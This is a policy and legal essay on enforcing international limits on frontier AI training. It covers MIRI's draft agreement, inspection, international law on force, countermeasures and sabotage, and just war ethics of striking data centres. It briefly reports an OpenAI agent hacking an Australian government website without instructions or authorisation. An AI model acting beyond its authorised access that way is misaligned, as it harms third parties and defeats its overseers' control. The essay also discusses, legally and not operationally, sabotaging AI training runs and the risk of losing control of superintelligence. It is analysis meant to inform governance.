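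*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) outlines a similar American system. Within six months, government agencies would publish hazard levels for AI, like those they already publish for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, and independent examiners inside the companies would check that these were in place. A published scale would help settle disputes, because the two sides would only have to establish which level a model had reached.

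### Abuse, capture and leaks

An agency that could shut down any large data centre would have enormous power, and MIRI's draft would give that power mainly to two governments. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus of its members, while other parties could only make recommendations. A state that objected could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters as part of its withdrawal.

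Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, so most countries already depend on foreign companies for advanced AI. Gomes argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative would deepen that dependence and push users towards unsupervised systems, and favours a multilateral institution for AI with a role similar to the IAEA's in nuclear technology.

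MIRI accepts that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse. It expects that perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company. To limit abuse, MIRI proposes shared control between states, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Its comparison is persuasive only if such a superintelligence is likely to arrive without an agreement. Otherwise, states would be accepting a powerful agency to prevent something that was unlikely to happen anyway. Giving all parties a vote on amendments would reduce the danger of abuse without slowing emergency decisions, though the two powers might resist it.

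One test the Institute for Progress applies to any near-term policy is whether the policy would create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. The institute recommends building the government's ability to test and verify before giving it broad powers to restrict.

Companies could also gain too much influence over the agency. CAISI's agreements with them are voluntary, so it depends on them for access to models, and a company can easily mislead a regulator that sees only what the company chooses to show it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asks the government to make CAISI its primary institution for frontier safety. Many independent experts also want a stronger CAISI, so the request does not prove that OpenAI expects a friendly regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that the obligations in OpenAI's plan must be taken on in order and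 have prerequisites that the plan does not state. An agency that took on the obligations before it could check them might have to rely on the companies' own account.

Political interference is at least as serious a danger. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the executive order. Foreign governments would have little reason to trust a compliance finding from an institute whose government can replace its director within a week.

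Inspectors from rival countries would make both problems less likely, because a company or government would struggle to win over both teams. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and read-only access to internal communications and work logs. The article argues that this low-tech method would make a slowdown verifiable now, without years of research on monitoring devices.

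Inspectors who read a laboratory's messages every day would learn company secrets, including its best training methods, and could remember many of them without copying anything. MIRI's draft lets its technical staff examine code and data only under supervision, logs their access and forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices. For challenge inspections, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of approved people to reduce delay. MIRI also notes that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

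These rules protect companies from the agency's staff better than from the two governments, which receive everything the technical body learns. A leak could also weaken the limit. If an inspector passed on a method that cut the computation needed for training by two-thirds, a secret project could gain about a year of normal progress at once.

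## The legal authority to act against another state

A compliance finding gives governments a reason to act, but it does not make every response lawful. Governments can always respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. Any stronger response needs a legal basis. If a state is training a model above the agreed limit and refuses to stop, other states' lawful options depend mostly on whether that state joined the agreement and whether they want to use force.

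### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has affirmed that the ban applies to all kinds of weapons, according to an article on Just Security. Bombing a foreign data centre is therefore a use of force even if it destroys only chips.

International law bars a state from using force on another's territory except with that state's consent, with the authorisation of the UN Security Council, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen set out these exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, which summarises their 2024 book chapter on sabotaging Chinese AI development.

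### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The ICJ reserves that term for the gravest uses of force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack.

Training a model involves no force. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out a response in self-defence. They were considering ordinary strategic competition. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would answer that the threat is far greater, but self-defence would still require an actual or imminent armed attack.

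How well the law of self-defence fits depends on the danger. If a government plans to use its model to disable a rival's nuclear forces, that operation could well be an armed attack, and the training run is preparation for it. If the danger is loss of control, nobody intends an attack, which matters because the International Court of Justice has treated intention as relevant. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the court noted a lack of evidence that Iranian mines had been aimed specifically at the United States.

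Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. That incident was far too minor to be an armed attack. But if an AI system killed people abroad, the victim state might claim a right to strike the data centres running it, provided the host state was unwilling or unable to shut them down. The United States made a similar argument to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria, and many governments have not accepted it. The argument also requires an attack to respond to, so it offers little legal basis for using force against a training run that has harmed nobody yet. Future of Citizenship's blog post *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (October 2026) discusses the international law on using force to stop rogue AI.

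### How close a danger must be

The usual test of imminence comes from a raid in December 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

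A training run rarely meets that standard. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a strike in the third month would come more than half a year before the model existed. MIRI's timetable also requires governments to wait for the accused state to explain itself, and governments that can wait have time to deliberate.

On the most restrictive reading of Article 51, a state may use force only once an attack has begun. On a more common reading, it may also use pre-emptive force, against an attack that is about to happen, but not preventive force, against a danger expected later. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general took this second view and said that states worried about a distant danger should take their evidence to the Security Council. The ICJ has never endorsed preventive force. In a 2005 case between the Democratic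 Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect perceived security interests beyond the article's limits.

Some argue for a wider reading because modern weapons can leave the victim unable to respond. A commentator quoted in *JUSTICE*, a law magazine, writes that no state can be expected to wait for a first attack that might destroy its capacity to resist. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments judging imminence should consider how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and whether they will have a later chance to stop it. The British government publicly adopted his approach in 2017.

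The best legal case for striking an AI project rests on Bethlehem's factors. The possible damage is enormous, and the last chance to prevent it, before anyone can copy the finished weights, may come long before the danger is visible. The case is weakest on probability. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so the attacker could not show that a particular training run would produce it. The factors help a government judge whether an attack is imminent, but an accident would still not count as an attack.

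A state that interpreted imminence this broadly would also give other states a legal argument for attacking it. If the last-chance argument justified an American strike on a Chinese data centre, it would justify a Chinese strike on Colossus 2 at least as well, since the largest known sites are in the United States.

Some scholars would still relax the requirement that a threat be imminent. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, favour letting AI systems lawfully authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent, a stance they call "highly provocative". Their proposal concerns who or what assesses a threat and does not address attacks on AI projects. The closest state practice is the bombing of nuclear sites. The Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, and lawyers dispute the recent attacks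 on Iran. Kushwaha and Jaiswal (2026), in *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51*, describe anticipatory self-defence as in crisis. Repeated contested strikes do not necessarily mean the law has changed, because governments may simply be willing to break it.

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have attacked data centres, but these attacks provide no precedent for a peacetime strike. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions these attacks raise. In an existing war, a data centre can be a lawful target if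 it makes an effective contribution to military action, whereas a state at peace has to justify starting the fighting.

### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council can act without waiting for an armed attack. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether a situation is a threat to the peace. Article 40 lets it order provisional measures while it considers the matter, and a temporary halt to a training run would suit that power well. Under Article 41 it can require all member states to impose sanctions, and under Article 42 it can authorise force.

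A "threat to the peace" need not involve an aggressor or even a breach of law. In 2014 the UN Security Council applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Council could therefore apply it to a dangerous AI project in a state that had signed no agreement, even if the harm would be accidental and years away. No other route offers such clear authority to use force in that case.

A UN Security Council decision to impose sanctions or authorize force needs the votes of nine of the 15 members, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could each veto measures against themselves or an ally, so Council action is realistic only against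 a state that none of the five wants to protect.

The Council could also make rules for all states in advance. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control exports of related materials. It binds even states that never joined the treaties on those weapons, because Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions.

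A Security Council resolution similar to Resolution 1540 could require each state to stop companies from training AI above a compute threshold. This would cover much of frontier AI development, since private companies do most of it. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one that is not acting under the lawful authority of a state, and an AI resolution with the same definition would exempt any laboratory whose government had authorised its work. The permanent members agreed easily in 2004 partly because they were regulating other people's conduct, whereas a limit on state projects would bind the United States and China themselves. Resolution 1540 also doesn't authorise force against a state that ignores it, so the Council would need another vote to authorise force, which a permanent member could veto.

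So far, the UN Security Council has only discussed AI. In December 2025, four of its members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI and that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

The UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that dialogue on AI "cannot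 be allowed to drift toward global governance".

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, summarises what all five permanent members told the meeting. France wanted common rules and stronger oversight within the UN. Britain called for transparency from AI companies, and China called for cooperation that balances development with security. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls. The United States said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. Given these positions, a resolution ordering a state to stop training would face at least one veto and probably two.

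A narrower measure has better prospects. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Security Council could base such a ban on Resolution 1540, which already covers biological weapons regardless of how a terrorist designs them, but the ban would not restrict AI training.

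Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the Council for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* finds that the Council has done little to work out how AI bears on Article 39, lacks structured access to technical expertise, and does not have the agreement among permanent members needed to create a dedicated AI body.

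### Countermeasures

A state that cannot use force may still be able to take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's breach. For example, it might freeze the violator's government assets or suspend an aviation treaty. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

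Countermeasures must be proportionate and aim to make the violator comply, not to punish it. The state taking them must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. They must also be reversible as far as possible. Freezing assets until the training stops would meet this condition better than destroying a data centre, which can't be undone.

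The commission's articles exclude force because of how states used it before 1945. They often punished breaches of law with armed reprisals, and each state judged for itself whether a breach had happened. The Charter was meant to end that practice by allowing force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If a treaty violation could also justify force, a state might lawfully go to war over a disputed count of FLOP.

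Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures, but a breach of an AI agreement would probably injure every other party. The International Law Commission takes this view of disarmament treaties, because each party limits itself only on condition that the others do. After a serious breach of such a treaty, the other parties may also suspend their own obligations, which under an AI agreement would allow them to lawfully resume development.

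If a state has not joined an agreement restricting AI development, other states usually have no breach to respond to. The ICJ held in the *Nicaragua* case that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments except rules the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, a state that has signed no AI agreement is free to train very large models.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a possible way around this. It argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, partly because the right to life requires them to take precautions against mass deaths. If so, even a state that had not joined a treaty would act wrongfully by letting a reckless project continue. But no court has recognised this duty, and it would not give regulators a specific FLOP limit. It is also unclear who could enforce it. The International Law Commission left open whether states that are not specially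 injured may take countermeasures when another state breaches a duty owed to the whole world. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. New rules would provide a firmer legal basis for enforcement than an implied duty.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation even if the other state did nothing wrong. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. The International Law Commission's standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck outside its territorial waters to burn the oil, and no government protested.

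"Imminent" is more flexible in a plea of necessity than in self-defence. Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned a dam project it shared with Czechoslovakia, fearing environmental damage. The ICJ rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were too uncertain, but it accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. This suits the argument about superintelligence, in which the harm may come long after the chance to prevent it. A government would still need evidence that catastrophe was close to certain, and experts disagree about whether it is.

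Two further conditions would make it harder for the leading AI powers to plead necessity. First, a state cannot use the plea if it helped to create the danger, and a government whose companies had been racing to build superintelligence would struggle to deny that it had. Second, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and lawyers generally consider the ban on aggression to be one. Necessity might therefore excuse breaking a trade agreement, or perhaps intruding into a foreign network, but not bombing a data centre.

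### Where cyber sabotage falls

Whether sabotage by computer is lawful depends on what it does to the target, because the law has no separate category for it. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes such sabotage unlawful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect.

An operation that physically destroys equipment most resembles a use of force. Many lawyers classify Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. They think corrupting an AI system's training data would probably not qualify as one.

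Below that level, the main limit is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide freely (its *domaine réservé*). Corn and Jensen say that whether sabotage is coercive depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. It may be coercive if it is meant to dictate China's conduct or deprive it of a protected choice. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could slow Chinese AI development without breaking international law, but stress that they do not advocate one.

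Enforcing a limit makes that conclusion harder to rely on. Enforcement aims to make a state stop something, which is close to the definition of coercion. Under MAIM, rivals would announce the threat of sabotage to influence each other's decisions. A quiet operation that only delayed a project might not count as coercion, but it would not deter anyone. Membership of an agreement also matters, because a state that has accepted a limit on training can no longer claim that exceeding it is purely its own business, while a state outside the agreement still can.

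Governments disagree about whether breaching another state's sovereignty is unlawful even without coercion, a question Corn and Jensen's summary does not cover. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts the governments' positions into three camps.

| Position | Supporters | When a cyber operation breaches sovereignty | Sabotage that halts a training run without physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
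| Pure sovereignty | France, the African Union | On any unauthorised access | Unlawful |
| Effects-based | Most Western and like-minded states | On physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions | Probably unlawful |
| Operational latitude | Britain; the United States, less explicitly | Britain does not accept a separate rule on sovereignty, and the United States has not committed itself | Lawful unless it is coercive or amounts to force |

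So the case for lawful sabotage is strongest under the legal view that suits states with powerful cyber forces. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards pure sovereignty, which the African Union has endorsed on behalf of its 55 members. He also points out that the American and British governments now treat AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, but under their own positions they would have no clear basis for calling an intrusion unlawful if a rival stole model weights or corrupted training data without causing visible damage. They could not then take countermeasures. A state that claims the right to sabotage foreign laboratories therefore gives up some legal protection for its own.

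Governments may also strengthen that protection through domestic law. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and van Benthem suggests in an article for EJIL: Talk! that such designations may affect how sovereignty obligations apply to attacks on data centres.

If the target state has broken an AI agreement, the disagreement about sovereignty matters less. An injured party could justify sabotage short of force as a countermeasure if it was proportionate and reversible. Pausing a training run might meet those conditions, but permanently corrupting a model probably would not.

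### Consent given in advance

States could avoid many of these difficulties by consenting to enforcement when they join an agreement. In the annotated version of MIRI's draft, Article XII ("Protective Actions") is meant to secure this consent. It lets any party act when it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to start. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

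The draft lets a party use this power only as a last resort, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not seize territory or change a regime, and it should limit harm to civilians where practical. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action, but the draft requires no prior approval, so a single government can decide that the evidence is good enough.

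*Article XII* bases this power partly on Article 51 of the Charter. It asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence would threaten everyone quickly and on a vast scale. By the usual definitions, though, most of the force it permits would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. The law of self-defence requires an imminent attack, while *Article XII* requires only that somebody is about to begin a project, which might take months to produce a model and longer to cause harm.

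The parties cannot widen the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter just by agreeing to a broader version. Under Article 103, a UN member's Charter obligations prevail over its other treaties, and a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. However, if nearly every state joined, the agreement would be strong evidence of how states now understand self-defence, and customary law can change in that way. A pact between two powers and a few allies would be much weaker evidence.

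Consent is a sounder basis than self-defence, at least between parties, but *Article XII* does not state it explicitly. The promise not to retaliate implies that each party accepts strikes on its own territory. A clause in which each party consents to specified actions at specified sites would be clearer. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and present the text as an illustration.

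Even a state's express consent to intervention might not be enough in a crisis. The African Union's founding treaty gives the organisation a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But when Burundi rejected a proposed African Union force in 2016, the other leaders decided not to send it. Lawyers also disagree about whether a government can revoke consent that it gave by treaty. If it can, a state could join the agreement, build a forbidden cluster and revoke its consent once an attack on the cluster had begun.

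A government can leave after giving notice. Under Article XV, the departing state acknowledges that cooperating with inspectors during the notice period helps the parties avoid using Article XII. This reads as a warning that the parties might use Article XII after the state has left.

The warning has little legal force, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state that has not accepted it. *Article XII* applies to non-parties that develop superintelligence "in violation of" the draft's other articles, but a non-party cannot violate those articles. The parties also cannot consent to the use of force on a non-party's behalf. If a strike on a non-party would be unlawful, threatening one is also unlawful, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers threats. The parties could lawfully refuse to trade with a non-party,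 subject to their existing trade treaties, or ask the Security Council to act.

The next table applies each route to a state that is training a model above one of the proposed limits in December 2026.

| Route | What it requires | Is the requirement met today? |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | An unfriendly act that breaks no existing obligation | Yes |
| Self-defence | An armed attack that has begun or, on the more common view, is imminent | No, unless the state is about to use AI in an attack |
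| Security Council action | A threat to the peace, nine votes and no veto | No, and the United States opposes a pause |
| A rule for all states, like Resolution 1540 | The same vote, followed by national laws | No |
| Countermeasures | An earlier breach and a proportionate response without force | No, because no binding limit exists, unless states already have a duty to regulate AI |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril, no other way to prevent it and no contribution to it | Doubtful, and generally not accepted as an excuse for force |
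| Cyber sabotage short of force | No coercion and, for most states, no breach of sovereignty | Disputed |
| Consent by treaty | An agreement in force that the target has joined and not left | No |

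## Ethical standards for using force before harm occurs

A strike on an AI project can be legal and still wrong. A government may have agreed by treaty to let others bomb its undeclared data centres without the consent of the engineers and guards inside. An illegal strike might also save many lives. Governments that would use force to uphold a limit therefore need an ethical standard as well as a legal basis.

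Little has been written about the ethics of using force against AI projects. The closest arguments mostly came after the US National Security Strategy of September 2002, which claimed a right to attack states before they became an imminent threat. These arguments concern nuclear weapons and terrorism, and some don't apply well to AI because the danger may be an accident that the developer also wants to avoid.

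### The just war criteria

Just war theory is a centuries-old tradition on when war is morally permissible. Its usual tests for starting a war are just cause, legitimate authority, last resort, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. Suppose a state has so far harmed nobody but is training a model on 100,000 H100s, and the training run will pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine months.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan writes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that defence against armed aggression is the only just cause for war that everyone except pacifists accepts. He argues that preventing a future attack can count as defence, since nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. This argument would cover force against a state that plans to use its AI model as a weapon. It is harder to apply to loss of control over an AI, which nobody intends. Steinberg (2005),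 in *Preventive war a useful tool*, would allow preventive force to stop the spread of deadly disease, which can also happen without an aggressor.

Legitimate authority to use force traditionally belongs to sovereign governments. But the governments best able to strike AI projects are also home to companies that would gain from a rival's loss, so they are poor judges of whether a strike is justified.

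Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, doubts that preventive force can ever be a last resort, because a danger in the indefinite future leaves time for negotiation, alliances and deterrence. A training run has a more definite end. A nine-month run leaves time for sanctions, but a much smaller run could break MIRI's ban within a month. Even then, a government could hardly claim to have run out of alternatives if it had never offered to limit its own laboratories. The philosopher David Rodin, interviewed in Gildea's *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, similarly thinks the 2026 war with Iran looks unnecessary because the United States could have kept to the 2015 nuclear deal.

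Proportionality requires that a war's expected good outweigh its expected harm. Lee argues that preventive wars usually fail this test because the danger lies in the target's intentions, so an effective war has to remove its leaders, which kills many people. A strike on chips would be much smaller, but the same leaders and engineers could start again.

A strike's prospect of success depends partly on how many other projects exist. If five laboratories posed equal and separate risks, destroying one would remove at most a fifth of the danger. If the attacker's own laboratories then reached the same stage of development, the strike would have changed little except who reached it first.

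Lee notes that some theorists weigh these tests against each other, so that a grave enough danger can make up for failing one of them. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would then find almost any strike justified. The debate shifts to how good the evidence must be, and what the target must have done, to justify a strike.

### How early a state may strike

In 1977 the political theorist Michael Walzer proposed that a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat", even if no attack is imminent. The enemy must show an evident intent to injure and be actively preparing in a way that makes that intent dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He still opposed preventive war against more speculative dangers. In *No Strikes*, published in The New Republic, he writes that the costs of such a war are near and certain, while diplomacy might avert the distant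 danger. He also concedes that weapons of mass destruction may have narrowed the gap between pre-emption and prevention. His test would not justify a strike on a careless AI project, however dangerous, because its developers do not intend to injure anyone.

In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) judges rules by what would happen if most states generally followed them. He rejects a general permission for preventive war because it would allow too many wars, base them on unreliable guesses about risk, and make all rivals threats to each other. He defends a narrower rule that permits preventive war only against rogue states, meaning those with a militaristic policy, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of using it, and a growing ability to do so. Under this rule, only the state under threat may act.

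Luban measures imminence by probability instead of time, and suggests 80 per cent as a possible threshold. He warns against reaching it by adding up small risks. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one attack within 15 years is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79 per cent,

but nobody would call that attack imminent. The judgement has to rest on facts about the adversary's plans. Many estimates of AI risk are cumulative in the same way, covering a decade or a century and several developers, so they would not justify a strike on any particular project.

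Luban's rule also excludes harm that is a by-product of other activity. Otherwise, he argues, a state that emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas would be a legitimate target. Loss of control over AI looks more like emissions than aggression. He also excludes threats to prosperity, since allowing force against them would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. By the same reasoning, China could not use force over American chip controls, and neither country could bomb the other's laboratories to protect an economic lead. Luban limits the right to use force to states under threat, but this safeguard would do little here, because if superintelligence threatens everyone, every state could claim that right.

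Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks Luban underrates the danger of accepting preventive attacks between rivals. When states generally do not strike first, each can safely wait, and its waiting makes the other safer. Once preventive attacks are acceptable, each has to fear that the other will attack out of fear. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who would try to kill regardless of what their victims did, since restraint cannot influence them. The United States and China respond to each other's behaviour, so his objection applies fully to them.

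Rodin adds what he calls the conspiracy paradox. If hostile intention plus preparation is enough to make a state a legitimate target, then a government that publishes a doctrine of preventive war and plans operations under it meets both conditions, so its potential victims may attack it first. A coalition that announced it would bomb the data centres of non-parties would face the same difficulty.

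The claim that permissive rules produce more war is uncertain. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, uses game-theory simulations to argue that they need not. Rodin finds the claim plausible but says there is little good evidence for it. Given the limited evidence on either side, the risk of nuclear war is a reason to keep the stricter rule between great powers.

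McMahan reaches a similar conclusion by asking what individuals may do to each other. In one example, a medical condition will paralyse you in a week, and an enemy has made detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police do not believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now, although no attack is imminent. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle, but that the evidence about what a state will do is almost never good enough in practice.

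Other philosophers also give more weight to the quality of the evidence than to how soon an attack would come. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, compares a 5 per cent chance of attack in three days with a 95 per cent chance in ten years, assuming that only an immediate strike would help in either case. He finds force easier to justify in the second case. An article published by the Carnegie Council likewise argues that pre-emption and prevention differ in evidence rather than in principle. This reasoning supports early action against AI only if those taking it can show that catastrophe is close to certain.

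### Holding the attacker to account

Philosophers who would allow some preventive force still have to decide who judges the evidence. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes that a state wanting to attack first make a contract with a diverse group of states and present its evidence to the Security Council. The state would also agree that an impartial body could review the attack afterwards.

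The review would check whether the attacker's claims were accurate and its actions proportionate, and the attacker would face penalties if they were not. If the attack turned out to be justified, the states that had opposed it would face penalties instead. The Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that no permanent member could veto it. If the Council blocked the attack, the state that proposed it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

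Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that an attacker could place assets in escrow beforehand, so that it could not refuse to pay compensation later. The agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981 used such an arrangement. An attacker might, for example, have to deposit $47 billion, roughly the price of enough H100s to match Colossus 2, and lose it if the attacker was wrong. The expected compensation would be $18.8 billion if the attacker was 60 per cent sure about the strike, and $2.4 billion if it was 95 per cent sure.

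The deposit would deter a government that mainly wanted to damage a competitor, but it would hardly affect one that sincerely expected extinction, because no sum of money compares with that. Preventing an attack based on a sincere mistake would require a check beforehand.

Reviewing a strike on an AI project would also be harder than reviewing the invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors could look for the weapons. Reviewers could count the chips, reconstruct the training run and examine any surviving weights, but they could not establish that the finished model would have escaped control. They could still rule on whether the project broke an agreed compute threshold, so the review procedure would work best as a supplement to a treaty with a numerical limit.

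The penalty for wrongly blocking an attack has a similar gap. If the catastrophe was human extinction, nobody would be left to impose it.

Lee doubts that procedures can make preventive force acceptable. Rules against war work partly because they are clear, and allowing exceptions under certain conditions replaces that clarity with judgements that are controversial and open to bias. Each approved attack also sets a precedent that later aggressors can cite. In *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), he objects that Buchanan and Keohane do not show why the people under attack are liable to it. In the case of AI, China would have no reason to accept the verdict of a coalition of democracies, and a strike approved by that coalition would carry the same risk of war as one without its approval.

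### What enormous stakes seem to justify

Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and a strike would halve that chance. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × (1/10,000) × ½ = 400,000.

If the strike would kill 1,000 people, it appears to save 400 lives for each one it takes. It would break even at a risk of one in four million, which nobody can tell from no risk at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that extinction would also prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the break-even risk to one in five trillion. The calculation would then permit attacks on almost any data centre and on many biology laboratories.

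The same method can also rule out the strike. If a war with a nuclear power would kill 100 million people, a strike that raised the chance of such a war by 0.4 percentage points would cause as many expected deaths as it prevented. The project might also have prevented other deaths, for example by helping to stop a pandemic. When every probability is tiny and uncertain, the result depends mostly on which ones the analyst includes.

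One reply is to require the same minimum standard of evidence however high the stakes. Bostrom himself set a high standard in 2002, when he wrote that a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign state could be a duty if inaction would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability". Dipert requires strong justification for each of four beliefs: the threat to the nation is substantial, the attack will come, it will be unjustified, and waiting would seriously increase the danger. If the four were independent, a government that was 90 per cent sure of each would be only 66 per cent sure of them all.

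A fixed threshold that permits force only when harm is at least 80 per cent likely would rule out force against a project with an even chance of killing everyone. It seems more reasonable to lower the required probability somewhat as the stakes rise, but never so far that a speculative risk is enough to justify force.

A second reply is to lower the risk estimate to allow for error and abuse. Governments that overestimate a danger are the most likely to strike, so the estimates that lead to strikes will be too high on average. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the true risk is a tenth of the estimate and that the strike has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people.

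| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths caused |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right and there is no wider war | 400,000 | 1,000 |
| The true risk is a tenth of the estimate | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| The strike may also start a wider war | 40,000 | 101,000 |

Independent review matters more as the number of states that could act alone grows. Suppose ten governments examine a harmless project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that somebody must destroy it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is

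1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

When several governments can each decide alone to use force, the one that most overestimates the threat is the most likely to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is an argument against Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement, which lets a single party act alone. Requiring a second government to agree would sharply reduce such errors, unless both relied on the same faulty intelligence.

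Blum and Luban (2014) argue in *Unsatisfying Wars* that no state may demand zero risk, because military force makes a state's own citizens safer by putting outsiders in danger. They propose checking whether a state's fear of foreign enemies is consistent with its tolerance of other risks, such as crime and disease. A large mismatch suggests that the fear is irrational. By this test, a government that lets its own companies run a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe could not consistently bomb a foreign company for running the same risk.

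### Who would die in a strike

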